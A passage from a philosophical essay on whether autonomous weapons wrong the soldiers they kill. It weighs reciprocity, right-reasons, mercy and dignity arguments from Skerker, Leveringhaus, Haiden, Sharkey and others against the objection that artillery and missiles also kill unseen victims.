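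An enemy army can be a just institution too. If its state largely respects the basic rights of its inhabitants, its soldiers have a duty to defend them. They could hardly do that without wronging opposing soldiers if those soldiers kept their full right not to be attacked. So Skerker and colleagues think of soldiers on each side as ceding that right to soldiers on the other, as long as the other side's soldiers follow the rules of war. The gunner gives up some of his protection, and in return he may shell the officer's army. But an enemy still wrongs him by killing him for fun or in a way that causes needless suffering.

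Under this arrangement both sides have the same permission to kill, even if only one has a just cause. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. Skerker and colleagues argue that a rule allowing only the just side to fight would be unworkable, because no international authority can settle which side that is.

### Why the permission stops at the machine

Someone with permission to shoot the gunner may choose whether to do so. Skerker and colleagues think only a being that can also have duties can hold such a permission, and they list ten capacities it needs. Five make a person morally responsible. She can act intentionally, is physically free to act or not, roughly understands how her actions affect others, can form an intention and carry it out, and can form intentions because she sees reasons for them. The other five make her morally mature. She can control her impulses, has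 interests that matter morally, appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her own and other people's interests, can judge when duty requires her to hold back, and can consider not using a right even when she is free to use it. A landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant but waits because he is seriously ill shows this last capacity.

An autonomous weapon might behave as if it had most of these capacities, for example by passing over a target because civilians were too close. But Skerker and colleagues doubt that it could understand the rule it was following as a moral rule, different in kind from a rule for matching shirts and ties. They argue that to grasp why killing is serious, one must first know what it is to have a life that matters to oneself and will end. Then one can see that another person's life matters to him in the same way. Even a sociopath values his own life, but they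 don't expect a machine to manage the first step, because they are sceptical that it could feel anything at all.

The gunner therefore can't cede his right to the drone. He has ceded it to the officer, but Skerker and colleagues argue that she can't pass her permission on. A client who lets her tax accountant see her financial documents hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm. A business executive can't hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Similarly, the officer may kill the gunner, but she may not outsource the killing to a drone, to which he has ceded nothing. If the drone only wounds him, he can reasonably resent her for using it, though he couldn't reasonably resent her if she had shot him herself.

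A gun raises no such problem because the soldier who fires it chooses the target. Distance doesn't change this, according to Skerker and colleagues. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine makes the targeting decision and can grapple with its seriousness, even if he never sees the result.

The two civilian examples raise different problems. The other accounting firm can have duties but lacks the client's consent. The daughter lacks the capacities needed to have duties, but much of what is alarming about her case is that she would negotiate badly, whereas the drone is supposed to follow the rules well. The accountant also does nothing wrong if he runs the client's documents through a program that flags suspicious entries, since he is still the one examining them. The officer would say the same about herself and the drone, and so would deny the examples' assumption that she has handed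 the killing over.

A referee raised a dilemma for Skerker and colleagues much like the one Sparrow faced. Either the weapon is too crude to follow the moral rules of war and is only a means of killing, or it can follow them and so counts as a moral agent, to which soldiers can cede their rights. Skerker and colleagues accept that crude weapons are only a means of killing. To show that a weapon could follow the rules without being a moral agent, they distinguish three kinds of mistakes that lead soldiers to break them. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake if he knows what to do but reacts too late, and a moral mistake if he has all the facts but weighs them wrongly. A machine that isn't a moral agent could follow the rules better than soldiers do by making far fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

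That seems right, but it doesn't show that using such a machine counts as outsourcing, since sharper sensors and quicker reactions would also improve an ordinary guided missile. Comparing what its camera sees with a description may not make the gunner's drone very sophisticated. If it doesn't, the concession about unsophisticated weapons oddly implies that the officer targeted him herself and kept to the agreement, and that an army could avoid the objection by using cruder weapons.

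A safer version of the argument would leave outsourcing aside. On this version, the gunner gave up only his right against enemies who decide about him in particular, so the officer broke the terms even if she is the one who killed him. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the terms are.

### A contract nobody signed

When Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers "can be modeled" as ceding their rights, they are working out which terms soldiers have reason to accept, though soldiers have never agreed to any such terms. The rules should benefit a soldier both when he attacks and when others attack him. For example, they should allow him to shoot the enemies he needs to shoot and forbid those enemies from making him suffer more than necessary.

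Judged this way, the terms might well allow autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues themselves point out that weapons better than humans at telling who is a legitimate target would give soldiers more assurance that nobody will kill them after they surrender. A gunner thinking about his own chances might rather face a drone that never overlooks a raised hand than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle.

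Skerker and colleagues say that supposing someone could cede a right to a machine would be a kind of category mistake. That may be true, but the gunner could cede to the officer his right not to be killed with one. A client can sign an agreement that lets her accountant use outside contractors, and a patient can let a surgeon operate with a robot. To exclude such terms, one would have to show that no soldier could accept them without demeaning himself, which is roughly what the contract was supposed to explain.

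Conscripts are another difficulty. Skerker and colleagues model only volunteers as agreeing to the rules, and leave out the more complex argument they think would bind conscripts. If the gunner is a conscript and never ceded his right, the officer at her console wrongs him too, and the contract can't explain the difference between the two cases. If he ceded it because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, it hardly matters whether anyone volunteered. Skerker and colleagues' treatment of civilians suggests the second answer, because they regard civilians as ceding some protection against the side effects of proportionate attacks without having enlisted. This makes it easier to include conscripts, but it also makes "contract" a rather misleading name for what binds them.

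Many philosophers deny that combatants have equal standing. On their view, a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the invaders wrong him whether they use a rifle or a drone. An invader becomes liable to attack by taking part in the invasion, not through an agreement, so it isn't obvious why only humans should be allowed to attack him.

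In *War, Reciprocity and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Miller agrees that a principle of reciprocity applies in war, but thinks soldiers still differ morally depending on the justice of their side. He also holds that principles of reciprocity are tied to particular cases and become general only through convention or law. If he is right, reciprocity alone wouldn't support a rule against all autonomous weapons, though it might support following such a rule once states had adopted it.

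Skerker and colleagues know that the doctrine is controversial, and not all of them are committed to it. They say their argument doesn't need a full defence of it, because anyone who believes in the equality of combatants will feel an aversion to killing by machine, whether or not the belief is true. One of them, who has spent a career working with the American military, reports that its members overwhelmingly believe in the doctrine when they face conventional enemies. This could explain the aversion well, but if the doctrine is false, it gives the gunner no grounds for complaint.

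### Trading places

In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, Brand starts from the idea that a moral duty must have the same authority over everyone, which he takes from Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant. His argument doesn't need a contract. A civilian in a war zone can demand that a soldier not target her, but she must then concede that he could demand the same of her if they traded places. Brand infers that two parties can share a duty only if they could conceivably trade places, and that this requires them to be equal in their basic constitution. He says machines don't meet this requirement, chiefly because they are not concerned with mortality as humans are.

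He regards this as a permanent obstacle, so he proposes a categorical ban. Skerker and colleagues are more cautious about the distant future, partly because philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility requires. Some think a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons but need not be conscious. The objection about ceding rights would not apply to a machine that could bear duties, but such a machine wouldn't satisfy Brand unless it also shared the human concern with death.

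Being mortal may help people to understand why killing is serious, but it doesn't seem to be a condition of having duties. A woman who is so sure of an afterlife that her own death doesn't trouble her can still understand that other people want to live, and she still has a duty not to shoot civilians. Even an immortal creature in a story could make promises to mortals and hold them to theirs.

The officer and the gunner can also trade places. The gunner could have launched a drone at the officer, and if she was entitled to use one, she would have to admit that he was too. The reversal fails only if the drone replaces her as the gunner's opponent, so Brand, like Skerker and colleagues, has to show that it does.

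### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made an earlier argument based on the machine's reasons rather than on reciprocity. They claimed that artificial intelligence merely carries out the rules in its program, so it can't act for any reasons, including the right ones. The drone fires at the gunner when he fits its target description, but not in order to protect the people he is shelling.

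Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopath who serves as a soldier and follows every rule of war without being moved by any moral reason. They think sending him into battle would be morally troubling, and that using the weapon is troubling in the same way. They count this as a reason against using it, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

Zając doubts the comparison. In real life nobody could be sure that the sociopath would keep obeying the rules, and it is hard to put that fear aside when judging the example. At least some machines might be more predictable. Zając also thinks it would be strange to tell the man that if he can't defend his country from pure motives, he shouldn't defend it at all, since other soldiers enlist for adventure, glory, a living or family tradition. If a sniper shoots a war criminal who is about to hurt a civilian, he saves the civilian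 whether he acts from mercy or from cruelty.

Purves and colleagues also accept a strange consequence about landmines. An ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims. A smarter one that could tell a soldier from a child would choose them, but not for the right reasons, so the objection would apply to it but not to the ordinary mine. They would sensibly weigh this against the smarter mine's advantage in sparing civilians, but it is still surprising that the ability to spare children should give rise to any moral objection.

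Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker, found another problem with the argument. If a machine can't act for the right reasons, it can't act for the wrong ones either. So if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern with reasons would favour the machines. Skerker and colleagues therefore require only the capacity to act for moral reasons. A soldier who kills out of hatred has this capacity, even though he isn't using it, so he still holds the permission that his enemies ceded.

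Real soldiers can meet this standard much more easily, but it gives the gunner very little, because the corporal who picked him without a thought has all the required capacities. Nagel wanted an attack to respond to something about its victim, and Asaro wanted somebody to consider the victim's life, but this standard requires only that somebody could have done so. A defendant whose judge sleeps through the trial gets no benefit from the judge's ability to stay awake. He can blame the judge for sleeping, and the gunner's family could blame the corporal in the same way. But they could also blame the officer who sent the drone, because she has the same capacities.

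### The power to hold fire

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus accepts much of the tool view but still objects to autonomous weapons. His article *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* describes them as carrying out targeting decisions that human programmers have made. He argues that they are bad because they replace human agency with artificial agency.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes the macro-choice someone makes by programming a weapon to attack enemy combatants from the micro-choice the weapon makes when it attacks one combatant rather than another. He doesn't think the micro-choice violates the victim's dignity, because soldiers often die for being in the wrong place at the wrong time. He is concerned instead that nobody can revise the decision to kill. A human soldier can refuse to carry out an order, but the weapon attacks once it has selected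 a target.

Suppose the gunner stops shelling for ten minutes, takes out a photograph and starts to cry. He is still a lawful target. The officer at her console is permitted to fire, and perhaps she should, but she might find that she can't bring herself to. In the software case, she has given up the chance to find out whether she could fire.

Leveringhaus holds that combatants have no moral claim against their enemies not to be killed, so he doesn't say the gunner has a right to this chance. But he thinks it can still be better to spare someone whom one may kill, for instance out of pity. So something of value is lost when a machine does the killing, though the victim isn't wronged. Leveringhaus grants that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, and asks only that the weapons' defenders meet a high standard of justification. His conclusion is weaker than the relational view but easier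 to defend, since he doesn't have to explain how the officer could have wronged a man she was entitled to kill.

It also allows a different remedy. The drone could warn the officer a minute before firing and let her call off the attack, so she could still hold fire without having to choose each target. Leveringhaus admits that an operator's real chance to override such a weapon might be extremely small. AI models that refuse some instructions complicate his contrast between soldiers and machines, though their refusals largely reflect how developers trained them.

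Zając thinks that the power to refuse matters mainly for its consequences, since an army of machines would never refuse to fight an unjust war. He is also sceptical about mercy, because other people may suffer for it. Near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge as they evacuated Richmond. He didn't have the heart to turn his artillery on them, and he hoped to capture them soon. But over the following week his men had to face them again in some of the most desperate fighting of the war.

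Grant knew the wider situation and had the legal authority to expose his men to the risk. Low-ranking soldiers usually have neither that knowledge nor that authority, and Zając expects their acts of mercy to have negative moral value on average. The gunner, for example, may kill one of the officer's comrades with his next shell if he is spared. This is a reason to be careful about sparing people, but not a reason to give up the power to do it. Letting an enemy soldier sleep might harm nobody if it happens an hour before the ceasefire that ends a war.

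### Behaving as a responsible soldier would

A machine could meet the standard of basic respect in Leonard Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* without having duties, reasons or the freedom to spare its target. Its actions need only be "functionally isomorphic" with those of a responsible combatant, meaning it does what the combatant would do. Zając takes a similar position, partly because nobody can inspect a soldier's mind. He holds that enemies have a right to certain treatment, but not a right to be thought of in a certain way.

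Kahn grants for the sake of argument that killing by machine expresses contempt, and asks how serious that contempt would be. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, badly damage people's ability to live self-directed lives. Other violations, including some forms of bigotry, are loathsome but do less damage of this kind. Kahn puts contempt for a combatant in the less serious group and thinks preventing basic violations takes priority. Suppose an officer fighting a just war can capture a position either with troops she expects to attack civilians or with a highly accurate autonomous weapon. Kahn concludes that she should use the weapon, even if doing so shows contempt for the enemy soldiers.

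When Kahn says that the contempt doesn't stop the gunner from living a self-directed life, this presumably means that the killing would do the same damage without the contempt. The wording sounds odd because the missile has just killed the gunner.

The standard also covers little of what anyone owes the gunner. Three of its four requirements protect civilians, and the other is only that the attack be militarily necessary. But a responsible combatant would also look for raised hands, and she might sometimes hold fire on a man crying over a photograph. A weapon that acted as she would must do these things too, so Kahn would need more than his four requirements, and somebody would have to work out what a responsible combatant does in cases no programmer foresaw.

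Skerker and colleagues wouldn't be satisfied even if the weapon matched her perfectly. They say that if a human and a machine each judge the same number of civilian deaths acceptable and attack on that basis, they are not performing the same action. Some actions do require more than the right behaviour. A company's automatic reply may contain every word of a good apology, but nobody has apologized to the customer. In other cases only the behaviour matters. A woman with a pacemaker wants it to work at the right moment and doesn't mind that it feels no concern for her. If Nagel is right that hostile acts are addressed to the people they harm, killing is more like apologizing. But the gunner dies instantly, so it is hard to say what the officer could have given him that the drone didn't.

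## If the death is the same, is the victim wronged by who decided?

Suppose the gunner has a one in ten chance of dying today if enemy officers choose each target themselves, and a one in eleven chance if their drones choose. He would presumably rather face the drones. The missile does the same to his body in either case, and he won't know whether a person or a machine selected him. If he would give up a human decision for a slightly better chance of surviving, it is hard to see how his enemies wrong him by letting drones decide.

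*Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly without effective medical care, and suggests that weapons that kill at once might be an improvement in terms of dignity. This is a reason to prefer precise weapons, but not a reason to prefer a machine's decision to that of the officer at her console, who fires the same missile.

The gunner's choice shows that he cares more about living than about who decides, but his enemies may still owe him a decision. A stranger who reads someone's diary wrongs them, even though most people would prefer that to having the stranger break their arm.

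Sparrow also distrusts preferences that people form under threat. He discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's operations, which are much more destructive. Civilians elsewhere might prefer autonomous weapons for the same reason. Sparrow answers that the attackers are in effect telling people to accept the machines or face something worse, so their consent is coerced even if it is rational. The gunner has less reason than a villager to complain of coercion, because he is shelling the other side, but he doesn't give up a claim merely by valuing his life more.

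A fairer test would keep the risk equal whether a human or a machine decides. Some soldiers would still want a human to decide, and others would not care. Defenders of the relational view have to explain what the second group would be overlooking.

### The right to a dignified death

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the appeal to dignity "an unusual, almost bizarre critique of autonomous weapons". He says that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". This seems right. The closest tradition is probably the ban on cruel weapons such as poison, and the gunner's missile doesn't violate it.

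Anthony Pfaff, a retired American colonel who wrote The Strategy Bridge's article on respect for persons, quotes Scharre and replies that Scharre misses the point. Pfaff agrees that death by robot is no more horrible than death at human hands, but his concern is who decides and what persons owe one another when they decide. The relation he describes requires only that the attacker's reasons take account of the respect due to the particular victim. The two need not communicate, and the victim need not know that anyone is about to act.

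Like Asaro, Pfaff compares the weapon to a program that judges criminal cases. He objects that the program can't put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. In a note he adds that autonomous weapons might learn to pick out relevant factors, but would still consider only reasons to harm someone. That is too strong, since a drone that holds fire when it detects raised hands has responded to a reason not to harm. He would do better to say that the machine can't discover a reason for mercy that nobody anticipated.

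Pfaff says the victim needn't be aware of the relation, but then concedes most of the point. He writes that an Islamic State fighter would have no idea whether a human or a machine process had sent the bomb that struck him, so it doesn't seem to matter much which it was. He thinks civilians are different, because it still seems wrong to him to leave decisions about their lives to a machine, even if it decides correctly. But he admits that most civilians experience the relation no more than combatants do.

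These claims conflict. If the relation requires no awareness, the fighter's ignorance can't show that it doesn't matter who chose him, and if his ignorance does show this, a civilian's ignorance shows it too. The fighter has made himself a target and the civilian hasn't, and Pfaff may be relying on that difference. It affects whether anyone may attack them, but it doesn't explain why a missing relation would matter to only one of them.

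### A switch only the operator can see

The gunner's two cases involve the same drone, which an officer can either control herself or leave to its software. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, expects armies to prefer such weapons. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, he points out that an outside observer would then find it difficult or impossible to tell whether a person had chosen a particular victim. Anyone other than the person who set the switch could say only that the killing might have violated the victim's dignity.

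Baker accepts that a violation can go unnoticed, since a peeping Tom violates his victim's right to privacy even if nobody catches him. But Baker considers hidden violations "an uncomfortably ethereal basis" for regulating something as crude as violence in war. He says that the laws and ethics of war focus almost entirely on preventing or reducing physical harm, and that self-interested states are more likely to obey pragmatic rules than exquisite ones.

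Baker also has doubts about the word "dignity". He quotes the philosopher Remy Debes, who says that before about 1850 English speakers hardly used it for a worth that all human beings have. Baker adds that China's submissions to the UN's experts contained essentially all the usual objections to autonomous weapons except the one about dignity. The word's history proves little, because Debes's own examples include abolitionists who opposed slavery while rarely using it. China's omission matters more to anyone who hopes for a treaty.

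The existing rules also differ less than Baker suggests. Leveringhaus describes one man who bombs non-combatants to scare the enemy into surrendering, and another who bombs a munitions factory knowing that people nearby will die. The victims of the two attacks may have identical injuries and never learn which kind of attack killed them. Yet the first attack is murder and the second may be permissible, partly because of an intention that nobody on the ground can see.

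Investigators can often work out such an intention from what the bomber aimed at and what stood there. But they would find nothing in the gunner's field to show how the officer had set her switch. They would need the drone's records, which her army might withhold or forge. This would be a serious problem for anyone enforcing a treaty, but it doesn't affect whether the officer wronged the gunner.

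### Wrongs that nobody experiences

The peeping Tom wrongs someone who never finds out. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden 2025), an essay on the dignity objection, mentions two more examples, mistreating a corpse and having an affair that one's partner never discovers. So a person can be wronged without feeling or learning anything.

In the two cases with living victims, though, the victim's loss is easy to identify. The woman at the window loses control over who sees her undressed, and the betrayed husband loses the fidelity his wife promised him. The gunner loses his life, but he loses it in the officer case too.

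A closer comparison keeps the outcome the same and changes only who acts. Suppose a hospital promises a patient that a particular surgeon will operate on him. Once he is asleep, an equally skilled colleague operates instead, the operation goes perfectly, and nobody tells him. Most people would say the hospital wronged him. However, the broken promise explains why, and nobody promised the gunner anything, unless soldiers really have the sort of agreement with their enemies that Skerker and colleagues describe.

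Haiden also cites a ruling by Germany's constitutional court, which held, partly on grounds of dignity, that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The passengers might have had only minutes to live, so the ruling suggests that who ends a life can matter even when it would have ended at almost the same time anyway. But the passengers threatened nobody, and the state would have been using them to protect others, whereas both the officer and the software attack the gunner because he is firing a gun.

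So the fact that the gunner never knows doesn't defeat his complaint. Somebody still has to say what the complaint is.

### Pleading and fear

The gunner might benefit from facing a human enemy while he is still alive, because he could appeal to that enemy's humanity. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, a survey by a computer scientist who supports a ban, cites a 2018 report by Amoroso and colleagues for the Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. The report distinguishes arguments from dignity about the duties of those who kill from those about the rights of the people they kill. One argument about victims' rights is that a machine denies its victim this chance to appeal. Sharkey also finds this argument in the work of Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon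 systems* (2018), a blog post, Heyns also called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

Haiden replies that engineers could program a machine to spare anyone who throws down his weapon. Surrendering to it might even be safer and less degrading than surrendering to people, who sometimes abuse or kill their prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, since a rule protects soldiers who surrender and a machine might follow it reliably. But a soldier can also plead for mercy that no rule requires. Suppose the gunner hears the drone but doesn't dare surrender, because his own sergeant would shoot him. He kneels and holds up a photograph of his daughter. The officer might let him live. Software might recognize his plea, but somebody would have had to decide in advance whether such pleas should count.

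This argument requires the victim to know that he is under attack and to have time to respond. It therefore applies better to a robot guarding a checkpoint than to a drone that strikes without warning. If the gunner doesn't know that anyone is watching, he has no chance to plead with a human either.

Fear also depends on what people know. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity*, ties human dignity closely to basic rights. On Sharkey's account, he is the main critic of the dignity objection. He complains that people apply the word to the whole human species, equate it with all of morality, or use it merely to express revulsion. He thinks it should refer to individuals and their basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. Soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, so he thinks civilians are the ones whose dignity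 is most likely to be at risk. (Many conscripts can't opt out, which he seems to pass over rather quickly.)

Birnbacher denies that an autonomous weapon demeans civilians merely by having power over their lives. He thinks it can violate their dignity by filling them with dread, as torture does by causing pain. These weapons are frightening because often only one side has them, nobody can predict or understand them, and they are bad at telling civilians from soldiers. Sharkey observes that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same kind of fear.

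The dread could be terrible, but it depends on what people believe, not on who actually decides. If the officer's army falsely announced that all its piloted drones chose their own targets, the villagers would be just as frightened. If it hid that software was choosing the targets, they might be less frightened. Birnbacher has identified a harm that the weapons may cause, but that harm doesn't support the relational view, which he wasn't defending.

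Another argument would give the gunner a complaint even if he knew nothing. Sharkey reports that the ICRC post considers the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that modern dignity gives everyone the rank that once belonged to nobles. It might then be beneath a human being to die by the decision of a machine, which is a lesser entity. As the post says, critics of the weapons don't argue this. They are probably wise not to, because even if everybody shares a nobleman's pride about who kills him, it doesn't seem worth protecting.

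### The people left behind

The gunner's mother may care who decided to kill him, even if he never could. She may want to know who killed her son, why, and whether anyone thought about him. The officer who launched the drone at dawn can answer the first two questions, and the drone's recording may show more of his last minutes than the officer would have remembered. On the third question, the officer would have to admit that she had thought only about men like him. That might hurt his mother badly, but the officer would wrong her by lying about it.

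An institution can accept some responsibility for a death it never decided on. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state could also pay compensation after a machine kills someone. But the families in the Bales case also knew which man had done it and that he would face a court, which compensation alone wouldn't have given them.

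These are the survivors' own claims. If the gunner has no family or friends, nobody can make them, and it would be strange if the officer wronged him only because his mother was alive.

The decision may also matter to the side that kills. According to Sharkey, Heyns thinks that machines compromise the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because those people lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Saxon's concern for the responsibilities of the living is similar. Haiden answers that whoever launches the weapon still makes such a decision. The officer does, though her decision is more general. In any case, any opportunity she loses was her own, so it can't be what she took from the gunner.

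Heyns also worries that people who can kill at the press of a button will start to think of their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative. He suggests states could guard against it by counting and evaluating the deaths and making those who launch the weapons justify themselves. Heyns may be right about the danger, but he is predicting what a practice will do to a society over time, and a single killing that nobody ever heard about would hardly have that effect.

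### A machine that feels nothing

Haiden thinks that many of these arguments have a simpler objection behind them, that something without consciousness is deciding to kill someone who has it. By consciousness he means the capacity for experiences that feel like something, such as being in pain or enjoying a meal. He follows the philosopher Uriah Kriegel in suggesting that this capacity is the source of human dignity. For example, a waiter has his own point of view, so he isn't just a minor character in his customers' lives.

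Haiden imagines a machine that goes to great lengths to avoid killing, even at the risk of its own destruction. In a sense, it takes more account of human life than an exhausted soldier might. If critics would still object to being killed by it, he argues, it must be because the machine can't feel the weight of its decision, not because it lacks thought.

This may well be what disturbs people, but consciousness alone wouldn't satisfy them. A trained attack dog is conscious but doesn't understand what its victims lose. The critics want the killer to understand what a death means, which may require consciousness but also requires more. Haiden also assumes that the machine makes the decision, but if the officer uses the machine to kill the gunner, one conscious being has killed another.

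His version of the objection is even harder to apply than one that depends on Baker's switch. The operator knows how she set the switch, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. If engineers built a drone that might be conscious, even the officer couldn't tell whether she had wronged the gunner.

Haiden doesn't endorse the objection. He finds the appeal to disrespect more basic than the others, and illustrates it with a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. He thinks this wrongs the pianist, however earnestly the critic does her job. But the pianist might be glad to have her because so many people read her reviews. Haiden concludes that people must first settle which acts really express concern for conscious beings, which leaves the matter roughly where Sparrow's appeal to convention left it. The comparison also makes the objection look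 stronger than it is, because a pianist wants someone to listen to him, whereas the gunner would much prefer that the officer never noticed him.

### Does the victim have to be able to know?

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons, like other weapons, compromise human dignity. But she thinks people disagree too much about what "dignity" means for opponents to rely on it alone, and she puts more trust in the argument that machines can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Her caution is sensible, since arguments that appeal to dignity can have very different requirements.

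The arguments from pleading and dread depend on the victim's awareness, so neither gives the gunner grounds for complaint about a missile he never saw coming. Answerability requires someone who can demand a justification, but that could be his mother or a court. Three other arguments don't depend on what the victim knows: Asaro's requirement of a considered decision, Sparrow's claim that nobody decides, and the argument that soldiers cede their rights only to enemies who can owe them something. An act can also express disrespect without the victim noticing, although some group of people must share the understanding that makes it disrespectful.

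Nagel seems to demand more, since he wants the victim to be able to recognize the attacker's attitude. If this meant that the victim must actually recognize it, the officer at her console would fail the test too. But one of Nagel's examples suggests a weaker reading. He says that someone who puts an unwilling child through painful surgery can tell the child that it is for his own good, as he would see if he were old enough. Nagel counts this as a justification one can offer the child, even though the child doesn't understand it.

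On the weaker reading, a hostile act can be personal even if its target never learns of it, just as a letter lost in the post was still addressed to somebody who would have recognized it as meant for him. A leaflet addressed "to the occupier" is less personal even if it arrives. On this reading, the gunner's ignorance would not count against the relational view, but its defenders would still have to show that the officer's order at dawn was too much like the leaflet.

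Defenders would also have to show that the wrong is done to the gunner. Leveringhaus distinguishes a tradition in which permission to kill depends on the killer's intentions from one in which it depends on what the target has done. If only the officer's state of mind is at fault, she may have acted badly without wronging the gunner. Similarly, a driver who gives a cyclist plenty of room while hoping he falls off has a nasty attitude but does nothing to him. Defenders must therefore say that the officer owed the gunner consideration. Asaro makes this claim when he insists that a life deserves consideration before anyone takes it, but nothing the gunner experienced gives further evidence to someone who doubts it.

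## Do human killers in modern war give their victims this recognition?

If the officer owed the gunner consideration before killing him, artillery crews owe it too, and they seldom give it. Armies usually kill gunners with other artillery. A radar tracks the gunner's shells to work out where they came from, and a crew several kilometres away fires at that location. Nobody sees him. Hardly anyone would say that the crew wrongs him, provided there are no civilians nearby. Yet the crew checks less about him than the drone's software does, since the software matches the camera image to a description. The gunner also has little ground to complain, because he has spent the morning shelling people he has never seen.

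The familiar-weapons objection starts from cases like this. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Artillery crews, missile officers and soldiers who lay mines rarely see the people they kill or know who they are.
2. So if it always wrongs a person to kill him when nobody has recognized him in particular, they wrong most of the people they kill, including lawful targets.
3. But artillery and missiles, at least, are legitimate means of war, and they don't wrong every soldier they kill.
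4. So it doesn't always wrong a person to kill him when nobody has recognized him in particular.
5. So the lack of such recognition can't by itself be what is wrong with autonomous weapons.

Jenkins and Purves raised a version of this objection in their 2016 response to Sparrow. They read him as claiming that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, either fail to convey respect for the enemy or convey disrespect. They called this distinction "illusory" and concluded that it can't be the basis for a moral difference between autonomous weapons and existing ways of waging war.

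Sparrow anticipated the problem when he compared autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and mines. He concedes that as long as people accept such weapons, it "might appear unfair" to reject autonomous ones on these grounds.

### Who sees the victim, and who chooses him

In typical use, the weapons differ in whether anyone sees the victim, chooses him, or knows that he in particular will die.

| Weapon | Does anyone see him? | Does anyone choose him? | Does anyone know that he in particular will die? |
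|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the shot is good |
| Artillery | Sometimes an observer does, but the crew doesn't | No, the crew fires at a place or a unit | No |
| Cruise missile | Rarely | Usually not, since planners choose a site | Only if they know who is there |
| Mine | No | No | No |
| Remotely piloted drone | Yes, often for hours | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not by name |
| Autonomous weapon | No | No, a human chooses only a description | No |

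There are exceptions. A rifleman who fires into a hedge to keep the enemy's heads down may see nobody, and planners may send a missile to kill one particular general.

The relational view has to distinguish the autonomous weapon from all other weapons, but the table doesn't support that distinction. It groups the rifle with the piloted drone, and the autonomous weapon with the mine and most artillery. The mine is arguably the worst, because it kills a medic as readily as a rifleman.

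Sparrow notices one difference among the weapons whose users don't know their victims. When a missile officer fires at a barracks, particular men may be asleep inside, even though he can't name them. When an engineer lays a mine, there may be no fact yet about whom it will kill. The software case is more like the mine in this respect. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter much. A baker who poisons a loaf and puts it on the shelf murders whoever eats it, even if nobody had decided to buy it when she poisoned it.

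### Condemning the older weapons too

Defenders of the relational view could accept that the artillery crew wrongs the gunner. Sparrow observes that people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, perhaps especially about landmines and improvised bombs. He says that comparing these weapons with autonomous ones might make people more uncomfortable with the older weapons rather than more comfortable with the new ones.

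People can turn against a familiar weapon. Most states, for example, have joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But the campaign for that treaty focused mainly on the civilians whom mines maim, often years after a war, so it doesn't show that people object to mines because nobody recognizes the soldiers who step on them.

Condemning artillery would be a much bigger problem for the relational view. A country could hardly defend itself today without shells, bombs or missiles, so the view would come close to the practical pacifism that Nagel mentioned in his footnote. Pacifism may be true, but someone who thinks that nearly all modern fighting wrongs its victims has little reason to single out autonomous weapons. The view would also have the strange implication that armies could keep their snipers and piloted drones but would have to give up their howitzers, even for shelling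 an enemy battery in an empty field.

### A standard that soldiers often fail to meet

Recognition might instead be a standard that soldiers ought to meet and often don't. Similarly, doctors should listen to their patients, even though many don't. Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue roughly this in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They want people who use violence to understand what they are doing and to be able to recognize when they should stop. They admit that humans constantly fall short, but object that autonomous weapons "lack the very capacity" to meet the standard.

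An autonomous weapon cannot notice a reason to hold fire, but neither can a howitzer. The officer in the software case is as able to notice one as the howitzer's crew. It would be fairer to compare whole ways of fighting by how often each gives somebody a chance to notice such a reason.

Renic and Schwarz make such a comparison, using the history of what they call systematic killing. They accept that all armies need systems, but they are concerned about violence in which calculating, classifying and optimizing for the kill matter most. During the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener had his troops flush out guerrillas in drives organized like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, tried to manage the war with statistics. The enemy body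 count became a measure of success, and many soldiers saw anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy.

Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people come to take part in such killing by drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorization lets people treat an order from above as settling the moral question. Routinization breaks the work into small tasks, so the question comes up less often. Dehumanization takes away the victims' standing as people to whom moral principles apply.

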